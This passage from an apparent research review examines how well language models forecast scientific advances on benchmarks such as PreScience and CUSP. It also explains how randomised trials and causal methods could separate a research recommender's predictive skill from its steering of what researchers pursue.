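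However, the model doesn't have to choose a direction, because it is given a research question from a later paper and up to five earlier papers which that paper cites. Before fine-tuning, the model that improved most scored 62.6 with only the question, 51.3 with only the earlier papers and 63.0 with both. Most of the useful information was in the question, but in real use nobody knows which questions next year's papers will address.

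*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with seven forecasting tasks, has a similar limitation in its writing task. It uses 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025, with the second year used for testing. The model receives the earlier papers that most influenced a future paper and has to write the future paper's title and abstract. Another model rates the similarity to the real abstract from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.64, and a version that could search the earlier literature averaged 5.86. Returning one of the influential papers unchanged scored 4.31, so forecasting added at most about 1.5 points.

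Another task, closer to what a funder would want, is predicting how each of 202 topics' share of papers will change from one year to the next. The best method explained 17% of the variation, and extending each topic's past trend in a straight line explained 15%. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple methods on this task, so a more sophisticated one might do better. When predicting papers' first-year citations, the best system was off by an average of 4.3 citations, while the average paper received fewer than six.

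Some of the language models in the writing task had knowledge cutoffs after the start of the test period. Ajith and colleagues checked whether this had inflated the scores and found little effect.

### Will an advance happen, and when?

The broadest test is CUSP, introduced in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It is built from 4,760 scientific events between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science events come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI events come from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards. To prevent leakage, Wu, Lu and colleagues dated each event by the earliest version of the paper they could find and removed newly coined names from the questions.

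CUSP tests whether a model can predict if an advance will happen, which approach will achieve it and when the result will become public. The model must also propose how to achieve the advance. One test case was the discovery that certain compounds could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. The result came out in December 2025. GPT-5.4 answered that nobody would show this by that month, chose the wrong approach from four options and predicted a date of November 2029.

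GPT-5.4, the most recent of the six models, chose the right approach 79.2% of the time overall, when guessing would give 25%. But the models were about 45% to 53% accurate at predicting whether an advance would happen. Wu and colleagues report that always answering "no" would have scored 57%, although this comparison is rough because they corrected the models' scores for any tendency to favour one answer.

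The yes-or-no questions may not measure foresight. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 49.1% for events after its knowledge cutoff and only about a percentage point higher for events before it. Since the answers for the earlier events could have been in its training text, the model has some difficulty besides prediction. It may not remember individual papers well enough, or it may struggle with how the questions are worded. The "no" cases are published claims that the evaluators altered, sometimes only slightly.

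All the models also predicted dates that were too late, with median errors from four months to more than two years. Wu and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution, and some of it probably is. But the test includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. If a model expected an advance in 2025 and it still hasn't happened, the test leaves out that overoptimistic forecast. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would therefore look too pessimistic on this test.

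### Why the results disagree

| Test | What the system is given | What it predicts | Comparison | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krenn and colleagues | Network of past papers | Which pairs researchers will combine | AUC 0.5 for random order | AUC 0.93 |
| Gu and Krenn | The same, with citations | Which combined pairs will be highly cited | AUC 0.5 for random order | AUC just above 0.67 |
| Wen and colleagues | Two ideas | Which works better | About 52% without fine-tuning | 77% |
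| Wang and colleagues | A later paper's question and sources | What later papers propose | 63.0 without fine-tuning | 69.7 |
| Ajith and colleagues | Past topic shares and author records | Change in each topic's share | 15% of variation for a straight line | 17% of variation |
| Wu and colleagues | A possible advance | Whether it will happen | 50% for guessing | 53% |
| Wu and colleagues | A problem and several approaches | Which approach will succeed | 25% for guessing | 79.2% |

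The high scores mostly come from narrower questions. Choosing the better of two ideas is easier than predicting whether anyone will make a given advance, because the choice doesn't require predicting money, effort or luck. A system can also rank millions of pairs well by identifying the hopeless ones, which are the majority, but this doesn't help it predict how fast an established topic will grow.

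Training matters too. Without fine-tuning, the models in Wen and colleagues' test were about as unimpressive as those in CUSP. Fine-tuning on 6,000 past results raised the score to 77%. Wu and colleagues didn't fine-tune any models, so their results don't rule out a similar improvement.

Comparisons between people and models gave opposite results. Given the same background information, human participants in CUSP correctly answered 73% of yes-or-no questions about 100 events in AI research, while GPT-4o, an older model, correctly answered only 52.5%. Most of these events may already have been familiar to people in the field. Participants were told to skip anything they recognised, but they could have half-remembered a result without realising it. In Wen and colleagues' study, experts did no better than chance when choosing between specific methods, and the evaluators excluded answers from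 experts who had read about both. Neither comparison is large enough to show whether people or machines are better at forecasting research in general.

### A finding that was known but unpublished

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penades and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language model agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, on a question that a laboratory had spent years answering but had not yet published on. The question was why certain pieces of mobile DNA, called cf-PICIs, occur in so many species of bacteria. How they spread matters because cf-PICIs can carry genes for antibiotic resistance.

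The laboratory had already found that cf-PICIs get into new hosts by using tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* reports that the co-scientist produced its hypotheses in two days and that the one it ranked highest matched this finding. The design rules out steering because the laboratory already had the result. It should also reduce leakage because the finding itself wasn't in the literature.

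Accounts differ on how much of the answer had already been published. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that the team's hypothesis was unpublished and that nobody had shared the findings. But a reader commenting on Slashdot's *Google's AI 'Co-Scientist' Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* (2025) quoted a *New Scientist* article that said the team had published a paper in 2023 on how these elements steal phage tails, and that the system had been given it. At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but later learned that they could also pick up loose tails outside it. The magazine suggested that the system may have succeeded by overlooking the limitation that had held the researchers back. José Penadés, one of the researchers, told the magazine that all the pieces had been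 published separately and that the system had put them together.

Given the 2023 paper, the answer was a smaller step than the headlines implied. The test still has some value, because many of these systems are supposed to connect scattered findings. A more serious limitation is that the test used a single question, chosen by people who knew it had an interesting answer. To estimate how often such a system is right, evaluators would need unpublished results from many laboratories, including some whose ideas had failed.

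### What the published record leaves out

A test may count directions that nobody has tried as failures. In Gu and Krenn's main test, an unstudied pair counts as low-impact even if it would have led to a breakthrough. Sourati and Evans's system can look for hypotheses that researchers are likely to miss, and it would do badly on a test like this when it succeeded in finding them. Their way of handling this problem bears on a separate question, whether recommended directions were worth pursuing.

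Published research is also a filtered sample of what people tried. Failed projects seldom appear in conference papers, let alone in *Nature*, so there are few real failures to train or test a system on. Wen and colleagues' unpublished ideas are the main exception among these studies, but they yielded only 33 usable pairs.

Scoring proposals by their resemblance to later papers favours the mainstream, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The Future Alignment Score has this bias partly because it counts only a proposal's best match. Suppose a proposal has a 10% chance of closely matching any given paper on its topic, independently of the others. The chance of at least one close match is 10% if one paper appears on the topic, and $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, if ten appear. A proposal in a crowded field can therefore score higher than an equally good proposal in a quiet one.

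This makes low scores hard to interpret. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas covered 28.5% of the keywords at the frontier of their fields the next year, while human papers that followed up the same earlier work covered 36.5%. The AI-generated ideas may have been worse at anticipating good research, or some may have been good ideas that nobody else had. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026), another benchmark for research ideas, argues that comparing an idea with one published paper penalises legitimate departures from that paper and doesn't show whether the plan would work. It checks separately whether an idea is new and whether someone could carry it out.

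None of these tests measures how researchers respond to a forecast. The closest is a simulation in which Ajith and colleagues used their models to simulate a year of AI research without any people. For each day from October 2024, the program sampled the number of papers and their team sizes, predicted who would work together and which earlier papers they would build on, and had GPT-5 write the titles and abstracts. Later papers could then build on these simulated ones. Over six runs, the simulated papers were consistently less varied than the real papers from the same months, although the predicted teams and sources were more varied than the real ones. The simulated papers also became less novel as the year went on, mostly because the models were increasingly repeating their own earlier papers. Most of the decline disappeared when Ajith and colleagues compared the papers only with research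 from before the simulation.

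## How can a randomised trial separate prediction from steering?

A randomised trial separates prediction from steering by selecting at random which directions researchers see. The directions shown and withheld are then alike on average, so a later difference in how many researchers pursue is due to steering, apart from chance variation. Observing a released system can't isolate this effect, because the system may recommend directions that were about to become popular anyway. Backtests can't measure it either, because they only test how well the system predicts what researchers do when they haven't seen its forecasts.

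A trial could run as follows:

1. The system scores a large set of candidate directions. The evaluators seal all the scores and write down what will count as pursuing a direction, and by what date.
2. The evaluators divide the directions into high-scored and low-scored and draw half of each at random.
3. They show researchers the directions they have drawn, all in the same format and without scores, and keep the other half hidden.
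4. When the time is up, judges who don't know which directions researchers saw decide which ones somebody has pursued.
5. The evaluators compare the four groups, leaving each direction in the group to which chance assigned it.

The judges in step 4 must not know which pairs the system recommended, because whether a paper pursues a pair is partly a matter of opinion. If a paper mentions both concepts but barely connects them, one judge might count it and another might not. A judge who knew that the system had recommended the pair might be more likely to count it, and that alone could produce an apparent steering effect.

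### Reading the four groups

Suppose a trial includes 200 directions like those of System A, the invented recommender whose forecasts raised pursuit from 40% to 70%, and another 200 that System A scored low. Each of the four groups then has 100 directions, and the results might be:

| | Hidden | Shown | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scored directions pursued | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
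| Low-scored directions pursued | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| High minus low | 30 points | 35 points | |

The hidden column measures the system's predictive skill, because nobody saw those forecasts. Researchers pursued 40% of the high-scored directions and 10% of the low-scored ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. The difference across each row measures steering, which is 30 points for high-scored directions and 25 for low-scored ones.

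A naive evaluator would compare the directions that the system recommended with those that it passed over, and find 70% against 10%. The difference of 60 points looks like impressive foresight, but half of it is steering:

$$70 - 10 = (40 - 10) + (70 - 40)$$

With 100 directions in each group, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 points for the steering effect on high-scored directions and ±11 points for skill. A trial of this size would separate steering from skill fairly well. It couldn't establish that high-scored directions respond more strongly than low-scored ones, because the margin on that 5-point difference is ±17 points. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 2,400 directions in each group. These figures assume that what happens to one direction doesn't affect the others.

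### Why show directions that the system rates poorly?

In ordinary use, a recommender shows only its high-scored directions, so evaluators see only the 70% and the 10%. The 60-point gap between them could be due entirely to skill or entirely to steering. Hiding half of the high-scored directions lets evaluators measure the 40% as well, which is enough to separate skill from steering for the directions that the system would normally recommend.

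But evaluators still wouldn't know whether the system's influence depended much on which directions it chose. The low-scored directions serve as a kind of placebo for testing this. In the table, showing them raises pursuit almost as much as showing high-scored ones. A random list would therefore have steered researchers nearly as well, and most of the effect comes from showing them any direction at all.

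In *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) emailed AI-written feedback to researchers who had posted preprints (papers put online before peer review) and sent a control group nothing. Some recipients may have gone back to their papers because the email reminded them to, not because of the feedback. Wang, Liang and colleagues considered sending the control group an email without feedback, but feared that people would dismiss it as spam. A recommender trial can avoid this problem by sending the control group a low-scored direction, which looks like any other suggestion.

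Expansion is also most likely among low-scored directions. If the score is a forecast of whether researchers will pursue a direction, one that nobody would otherwise take up should get a low score.

One objection is that researchers who trust the system could spend years on a direction without knowing that it scored poorly. How serious this is depends on what the score forecasts. A low forecast of pursuit means only that few people are likely to work on a direction, which may still be excellent. A low forecast of success is a better reason for concern, and evaluators might limit the trial to directions with mid-range scores. They can also ask experts to remove dangerous or plainly hopeless directions before the draw, and tell participants that the list mixes high and low scores.

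Telling people that the system wouldn't normally recommend half of the list will probably make them follow it less, so the trial may underestimate how much an ordinary release would steer them. That risk seems worth accepting, because the alternative is to deceive people about advice on their careers.

### Is it wrong to hide good advice?

The opposite complaint, that a trial hides useful recommendations, holds only if the hidden directions deserved researchers' attention. In the example, researchers pursue 30 fewer of the 100 hidden high-scored directions than they would have if they had seen the recommendations. If we already knew that those directions deserved attention, there would be less need for a trial.

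A recommender has to leave out most directions even without a trial. The Science4Cast competition asked systems to rank 10 million pairs of concepts, far more than anyone could read. If a system can show 200 directions and has 400 with nearly equal scores, choosing 200 of them at random deprives researchers of very little. Including the low-scored group deprives them of more, because it takes up space on the list that better-scored directions could have filled.

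Evaluators can also hide fewer directions. If they show 160 of the 200 high-scored directions and hide 40, instead of splitting them equally, the margin of error grows by roughly a quarter, and they would need about 56% more directions in total to get the original margin back. They can exempt urgent advice, such as a possible treatment during an epidemic, from the random draw, as long as they set it aside beforehand and leave it out of the comparison.

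Evaluators can also publish the hidden directions when the trial ends, but they can then no longer learn what would have happened to those directions in the longer run if they had stayed hidden.

### Keeping the forecasts sealed

Sealed forecasts are valuable even before any randomisation. Their outcomes lie in the future, so they can't have leaked into the system's training data, a constant worry when backtesting language models. A developer can deposit the forecasts with an outside body or publish a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone edited the file but doesn't reveal its contents. The seal should also cover the forecasts for shown directions. Otherwise the developer could later revise a score and claim it was the original forecast.

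Sealing recommendations is harder once a system is in daily use. A researcher who can ask the recommender anything may ask about a hidden direction and get an encouraging answer. The developer could block such answers during the trial, or at least record who asked. A colleague who has seen the sealed file might also mention its contents.

Leaks of this kind make the steering effect look smaller. Suppose researchers find out about 20% of the hidden directions and respond as if the system had shown them. Pursuit of hidden high-scored directions rises from 40% to

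$$0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 46\%$$

and the apparent steering effect falls from 30 points to 24. Pursuit of hidden low-scored directions rises from 10% to 15%, so measured skill is 31 points instead of 30. In this example, then, leaks hide the system's influence but barely affect the estimate of its skill.

A recommendation can also make people think of a similar direction in the hidden group. Someone who sees a suggestion about generating images may try the same method on video. Evaluators can reduce this by randomising whole clusters of related directions, so that each cluster is either shown or hidden, though this leaves fewer independent units to compare. Recommended directions can also draw researchers away from hidden ones, which distorts the comparison the opposite way, and measuring that requires a different design.

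Other recommenders can still influence research when one system's forecasts are sealed. If another recommender has learned from the same papers and suggests the same directions, the hidden group shows what happens without this system but with the other still in use.

### Assigning the forecast itself at random

Besides randomising whether researchers see a direction, a trial can randomise what they are told about it. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes a method for checking whether predictions influence yes-or-no outcomes. Evaluators assign each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin toss, then compare the two groups' outcomes with a standard statistical test, such as the chi-squared test. If the outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions must have influenced them.

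A competent forecaster says "yes" to cases that were already likely to turn out that way, so outcomes will differ between the "yes" and "no" groups even if nobody hears the predictions. Assigning predictions by coin toss is therefore essential, because it breaks the link between a case's features and its prediction.

This method doesn't need a working model, so a funder could find out whether researchers respond to forecasts at all before anyone builds a recommender. But it measures only steering. To measure predictive skill as well, evaluators would have to seal a real system's forecasts first and publish no forecasts for a third group of directions.

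The ethical problem is also worse than before. Showing a low-scored direction without its score leaves researchers to judge it for themselves, whereas showing a random prediction may lead them to believe that a promising direction will fail. A less harmful version would vary the published number only within the system's uncertainty. If the system can't distinguish a 60% chance from a 70% chance, publishing either one is defensible. The trial would have to be much larger, though, to detect the effect of such small changes.

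### How many directions does a trial need?

Gower-Winter and Krempl derive a formula for the number of cases needed in each group, which simplifies to

$$N = \chi^2_\delta \times \frac{2\bar{\alpha}(1 - \bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)^2}$$

Here $\alpha_1$ is the chance of the outcome after a prediction of "yes", $\alpha_0$ is the chance after "no", and $\bar{\alpha}$ is their average. The test result is significant if it reaches the threshold $\chi^2_\delta$, which is 3.841 at the usual 5% level.

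The formula for $N$ comes from the chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the average numbers of outcomes of each kind in the two groups are from what one would expect if the predictions made no difference. Setting the statistic equal to the threshold and solving for $N$ gives the formula. The same calculation works for hidden and shown directions, with $\alpha_0$ as the rate of pursuit when hidden and $\alpha_1$ as the rate when shown.

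For System A's high-scored directions, the rates are 40% and 70%:

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2 \times 0.55 \times 0.45}{0.3^2} = 3.841 \times 5.5 \approx 21$$

If exposure only raises pursuit from 5% to 7%, the formula gives

$$N = 3.841 \times \frac{2 \times 0.06 \times 0.94}{0.02^2} = 3.841 \times 282 \approx 1{,}083$$

These sizes are too small. The formula uses average results, so a trial of this size will miss the threshold about half the time by chance. Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which takes roughly twice as many directions. A standard calculation gives about 42 directions per group in the first example and 2,200 in the second.

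| Rates being compared | Per group, by the formula | Per group, for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 70% | 21 | 42 |
| 65% and 70% | 674 | about 1,380 |
| 5% and 7% | 1,083 | about 2,200 |
| 2% and 3% | 1,872 | about 3,800 |

The second row is the gentler design described above. With the response function assumed earlier for System A, publishing 60% leads to a 65% chance of pursuit, and publishing 70% leads to a 70% chance. The last row is closer to Science4Cast, where researchers connected only about 1–3% of the unconnected pairs within three years. Evaluators can keep the trial manageable by choosing directions that researchers have a fair chance of taking up, or by defining pursuit more broadly than publishing a paper.

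### Where the test fails

Gower-Winter and Krempl first tried their method on simulated outcomes. Ten cases per group were enough when the two chances were far apart, but even 10,000 were too few when the chances were almost equal. They use the term "regions of indistinguishability" for the combinations that a trial of a given size can't reliably detect.

They then took six ordinary datasets, on subjects such as breast cancer, loans and crowdfunding, and added artificial effects of prediction on the outcomes. The method worked better in larger datasets and worse when one outcome was much more common than the other. It needed fewer cases in a setting where only a wrong prediction could change the outcome.

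To test real behaviour, they needed data with randomly assigned predictions, but knew of no dataset made for the purpose. They instead used records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese online fashion shop that had placed some of its recommended clothes at random positions on the page. They used position (left or right) as a substitute for the prediction, and clicks as the outcome. Position had a detectable effect on clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87).

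The effect in the men's section was tiny, however, and clicks were rare. With samples of 100,000, the method detected the effect only 52% of the time. Discarding most of the unclicked displays made detection easier, but with samples of 1,000 the method still found the effect only 23% of the time. The method rarely raised an alarm in the women's section, which Gower-Winter and Krempl treat as a case with no effect. Their reasoning is slightly circular, because their only evidence that there was no effect is that the same test had found none there. A position on a web page is also not really a forecast, so the study shows that the method runs on real data more than it shows anything about predictions.

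The test can miss effects that differ between cases, however large the trial is. If favourable forecasts draw researchers into some directions and drive them out of others, the two effects can cancel out, and the test will detect no effect. Analysing crowded and quiet fields separately might reveal both effects, but evaluators would have to suspect that crowding mattered. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that their test can show that predictions influence outcomes, but that a negative result can't show that they don't.

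They also assume that outcomes arrive promptly and that the records are correct. Neither assumption is safe in science, where a project may take years and a team that tried an idea and gave up may leave no record of it.

Simply monitoring a released system seems to work less well. Gower-Winter and Krempl compared their method with an earlier one that looks for a change in the share of positive cases a model correctly identifies after release. The earlier method was less consistent, even though it used whole datasets and theirs used 10% of the cases. The comparison may be unfair because they had to rebuild the earlier method from a written description.

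### A trial that changed Wikipedia

*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (Thompson and Hanley, 2017) gives good evidence that what scientists see can change what they write. In its randomised trial, doctoral students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover, such as the synthesis of hydrastine. The experimenters uploaded a random half or so in January 2015 and held back the rest as a control group, having matched the two halves by author, branch of chemistry and type of topic.

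Scientists hardly ever cite Wikipedia, so Thompson and Hanley measured the effect by how similar the wording of papers in 50 chemistry journals was to each of the 43 articles. Their similarity measure gives more weight to rare words, so sharing "hydrastine" counts for more than sharing "reaction". They compared papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month period that began three months after it.

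The average similarity between the papers and the hidden articles fell by 0.026 percentage points, while for the uploaded articles it rose slightly. The difference between the two changes was 0.033 points, about 2% of the average similarity of 1.48%. Without the control group, a before-and-after comparison would have missed most of the effect, because the general drift in vocabulary was nearly as large.

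The 2% effect was concentrated in the papers closest to each topic. Thompson and Hanley estimate that each uploaded article influenced about 250 papers to some extent. This figure is rough because they assume that the effect was confined to the most similar 4% of papers, and they scale up the result from one publisher, Elsevier, to the whole market.

The trial gives less clear evidence about research directions. The effect was largest in the introductions of papers, where scientists explain how their work relates to the field. It was less than half as large in the methods sections, where it was only about 1.3 times its standard error, which most statisticians wouldn't count as evidence of an effect. So Wikipedia may have changed how chemists described their work without changing what they worked on. The trial may also have ended too soon to tell, because chemists usually plan experiments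 well before they publish them. Thompson and Hanley couldn't easily extend it, since other people kept editing the uploaded articles until they no longer resembled the originals.

The estimates also depend on the analysis. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure of similarity and reported that Wikipedia influenced about one in every 830 words in related papers. It found suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Wikipedia brings citations to the papers it references. The later version uses statistical models designed for counts and reports that these papers received 91% more citations, but an ordinary regression on the same 107 references still shows no significant effect. The change in wording appears in both versions, so it deserves more confidence than the gain in citations.

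A second round with 45 econometrics articles had less than a thirtieth as many readers per article as the first, and Thompson and Hanley considered it too weak to interpret. A trial of a recommender with few readers would have the same problem.

### Trials of advice and opportunity

Thompson and Hanley's articles summarised existing knowledge without forecasting anything or suggesting what to do next. No published trial seems to have randomised research suggestions and then measured which topics scientists chose, but a few trials come close.

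In an older trial, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017, *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*) made it easier for scientists at the same institution to find out about one another. The chance that a given pair would apply for a grant together rose from 0.16% to 0.28%, a 75% increase, which suggests that even a light intervention can change whom scientists work with. But because the outcome is so rare, a trial would need about 11,700 pairs per group to have even a 50% chance of detecting a change of this size, according to Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula.

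The trial of AI feedback by Wang, Liang and colleagues is the largest of the group, with 31,020 preprints in 150 fields. For about half of the preprints, they emailed the authors a link to comments from a language model. Within a month, the emailed authors had posted about 5 more revisions per 1,000 papers than the control group, which had posted roughly 40. Over the next year, those who had previously shown little sign of using language models also used them slightly more in their abstracts, according to a program that estimates how much of a text such a model wrote. Advice from a machine can therefore slightly change what scientists do. But the comments were about existing papers, and nobody measured whether the authors changed topic.

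In the trial, the experimenters found that authors had revised almost 10% of the papers after the feedback was written but before it was sent. They dropped these papers from both groups, because the feedback couldn't have caused those revisions. Researchers will likewise take up some directions after a recommender scores them but before it shows them, and evaluators should remove these directions from both the hidden and shown groups.

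Danquah, Jegede and Koning (2025), in *Funding Opportunities and the Rate and Direction of Scientific Research in Developing Countries*, registered a trial that measures topic choice. They planned to invite about 500 scientists from five West African countries to submit proposals to an online conference, and to tell a random half that the winners could receive a grant. One main outcome is how far each scientist's proposal moves from their current topic. The registry entry gives no results. The trial would show whether money changes the direction of research, not whether advice does, but a recommender trial could use the same design and replace news of the grant with a list of suggested directions.

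### When researchers ignore the advice

Many people who receive a recommendation will never read it. An intention-to-treat analysis still counts them as treated. In the feedback trial, Wang, Liang and colleagues counted everyone they had emailed, including those who never opened the link. Thompson and Hanley likewise counted an article as uploaded even if Wikipedia's editors rejected it for rewriting or merged it into another page.

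Researchers who take the advice differ from those who don't in ways that also affect what they go on to do, so comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of the advice. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that similarity to scientists' own ideas was the strongest single driver of whether they adopted AI-generated ones. A scientist who adopts such an idea may well have pursued a similar one without the recommendation, so counting adoptions would probably overstate how much the recommender steers research.

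Evaluators can correct for partial uptake without making this mistake. Suppose that only half of the shown directions ever reach someone able to act on them, and that pursuit is 40% among hidden directions and 55% among shown ones. If showing a direction has no effect unless it reaches such a person, the whole 15-point increase must come from the half that did. The average effect on those directions is

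$$\frac{55 - 40}{0.5} = 30 \text{ points}$$

A funder can expect the 15-point effect from releasing the system as it is, while the 30-point effect suggests what might happen if more people read its recommendations. Low readership means a trial needs more directions to detect an effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula gives about 85 directions per group to distinguish 40% from 55%, compared with 21 to distinguish 40% from 70%.

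Some groups may also follow advice more than others, which an average effect would not show. The effect of the AI feedback on revisions was clearest among authors outside English-speaking countries and those with less experience or fewer well-cited papers. If responses to research recommendations follow the same pattern, a recommender might steer newcomers without influencing established laboratories, and a trial that followed only senior scientists would not detect the effect.

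### Waiting for the outcome

The hardest practical problem is that a direction may take years to produce a paper, and developers may have replaced the recommender several times by then. For example, a trial that finishes in 2030 could evaluate a system that nobody has used since 2027.

Evaluators could get results sooner by measuring earlier signs of pursuit, such as grant proposals, study registrations and preprints, which appear long before the final paper. Danquah and colleagues' plan relies on proposals and was supposed to take seven months. However, proposals take little effort to write, and some researchers may propose a fashionable topic without ever working on it. Evaluators could report the early results but keep tracking the research directions to check whether the groups that differed in proposals also differ in papers.

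Evaluators should allow the same amount of time for hidden and shown directions before checking outcomes. Counting only finished projects could bias the comparison, because quick projects finish first and a recommendation may lead people to choose quick ones. Evaluators can avoid this by checking whether somebody has pursued each direction within two years of the draw, since every direction then has an answer on the same day.

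The results may also apply to later versions of the system. How researchers react to a recommendation probably depends less on the version of the model than on habits, funding and trust, which change more slowly. Developers can use the hidden directions as a holdout set to test or retrain later versions, as long as those versions haven't already learned the outcomes. A developer who runs a small trial with every major release would gradually learn whether the steering effect is stable, and wouldn't have to wait for one trial to finish before starting the next.

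## What can be learned without an experiment?

Most recommenders will probably reach researchers without a randomised trial. Their developers will then have only deployment records, which list each direction, the system's published forecast for it, and whether anybody pursued it. These records can show that forecasts closely matched outcomes without showing how much of the match was due to steering.

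Suppose a system publishes a forecast of 70% for every direction in growing fields and 30% for every direction in shrinking ones, and researchers then pursue exactly those shares. Without the forecasts, researchers might have pursued the same shares, or they might have pursued half of the directions in both kinds of field, in which case the forecasts raised one rate by 20 points and lowered the other by 20. The records are the same either way. Collecting more of them doesn't help, because they never include a direction in a growing field with a forecast of 30%.

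Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this problem is general. The quantity they want to know is

$$\mathcal{M}(x,p) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(P = p)\,]$$

$X$ stands for a direction's features, $P$ for the published forecast and $Y$ for the outcome. $\mathrm{do}(P = p)$ means setting the forecast to $p$ regardless of the features. $\mathcal{M}$ is therefore a response function with a separate curve for each kind of direction. If the system always computes the same forecast from the same features, the records contain only one point on each curve, and evaluators can't work out the rest from the data alone.

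Leaving the forecasts out of the analysis doesn't avoid the problem. If every 10 points added to a forecast raise pursuit by 5 points, as with System A, a new version that publishes forecasts 20 points higher will raise pursuit by 10 points. A model trained only on features and outcomes from the old version will miss this change. To predict it, evaluators need either forecasts that vary for reasons unrelated to the research direction or assumptions about how features and forecasts combine to affect outcomes.

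### Forecasts that vary by chance

Some systems add random noise to their outputs to protect people's privacy, so two cases with the same features can get different forecasts. Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use such variation by training a second model to predict the outcome from both the features and the published forecast.

To try this with a recommender built on a language model, the developer would have to log the forecast each researcher saw. Using only the first answer to each question would also be safer, because researchers already keen on a direction may keep asking until they get an encouraging forecast, and their enthusiasm would then look like an effect of the forecast.

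More noise and more directions both make the estimated response more precise. For an outcome that happens about half the time, the standard error of the estimate is roughly $0.5/(s\sqrt{n})$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the number of directions. With noise of 5 percentage points and 10,000 directions, the standard error is 0.1, which is small enough to detect System A's response of 0.5. With the same noise and 400 directions, the standard error is 0.5, as large as the response itself.

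Noise also provides information only about forecasts the system might have published. If the noise never moves a forecast by more than 10 points, developers can't learn from the records what a 40-point change would do. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore advise developers to use such estimates for small updates and explore larger changes gradually.

### Cut-offs

A recommender that shows only its 200 highest-scored directions shows number 200 but not number 201, although their scores may be almost identical. If the rate at which researchers pursue directions jumps at the cut-off while everything else changes gradually, the jump is the steering effect for directions near the cut-off. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

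Few directions lie close to the line between those researchers saw and those they didn't, which makes the effect hard to estimate precisely. Suppose researchers pursue 45% of the 50 directions just above the line and 30% of the 50 just below. The 15-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about ±19 points, so the effect could be zero. With 500 directions on each side, the margin would fall to about ±6 points, but directions that far apart in the ranking also differ in ways other than whether researchers saw them.

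The comparison also fails if the developer picks some borderline directions by hand, since those above the line may then be better. It can mislead, too, if neighbouring directions compete for researchers. Suppose numbers 200 and 201 are so similar that the same people could work on either. If 200 gains researchers at the expense of 201, pursuit might go from 35% for both to 40% for 200 and 30% for 201. Evaluators would see a 10-point jump even though the total amount of research hadn't changed.

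Even an unbiased estimate from a cut-off applies only to directions that barely made the list. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that a cut-off can be used to estimate the effect for all directions if the forecast adds the same amount to the outcome regardless of a direction's features. That assumption is doubtful for research, where a recommendation might transform an obscure topic but make no difference to a famous one.

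### Display order

Hardt and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the order in which a platform displays items, in a method they call the discrete display design. When two items have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in scoring would swap them. The effect of moving an item between first and second place therefore gives a lower bound on the platform's performative power, as does the measured effect of any single action.

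One example is a study of search advertising by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which compared advertisements that were close to swapping places. Being first instead of second brought 0.0048 more clicks per display. That is a 21% increase over the average for second place, but only one extra click for every 208 displays.

Clicks would be a poor measure of whether researchers pursue a direction, because more people may read about the direction at the top of a list without any of them changing what they work on. The bound also assumes that what one viewer sees doesn't affect what another does. This would be false whenever a researcher dropped a topic because a rival who had seen the recommendation got there first.

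The effect of display order in science is hard to isolate from a preprint server's daily announcements if new papers are listed in order of arrival. Authors who badly want readers can time their submissions to come first, and their papers may differ from the rest. A random order would remove this problem, but the results would still show only which finished papers people read and cite. Evaluators would have to follow the readers for longer to learn whether any of them changed research direction.

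### Inferring the effect from the shape of the data

Steering can sometimes be separated from prediction even when the forecasts contain no randomness and no jumps. Suppose $x$ is a topic's recent growth on a scale from 0 to 1, and the chance of pursuit is $0.1 + 0.3x + 0.5p$. If the system publishes $p = x^2$, the outcomes follow

$$0.1 + 0.3x + 0.5x^2$$

Evaluators who know that growth alone would produce a straight line can attribute the curve to the forecast, and the last coefficient, 0.5, is the response to the forecast. If the system published $p = x$ instead, the outcomes would follow $0.1 + 0.8x$, and nobody could tell how much of the 0.8 was due to the forecast.

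The method works when the forecasting model is more complicated than the process it predicts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect this to be common, because modern models often have far more parameters than they need. The assumption is hard to defend for research topics. Popular concepts may attract new work because they are already popular, so pursuit could rise more and more steeply with growth even if nobody published a forecast. Evaluators would mistake that curve for steering by the forecast, and they could not detect the mistake from the records.

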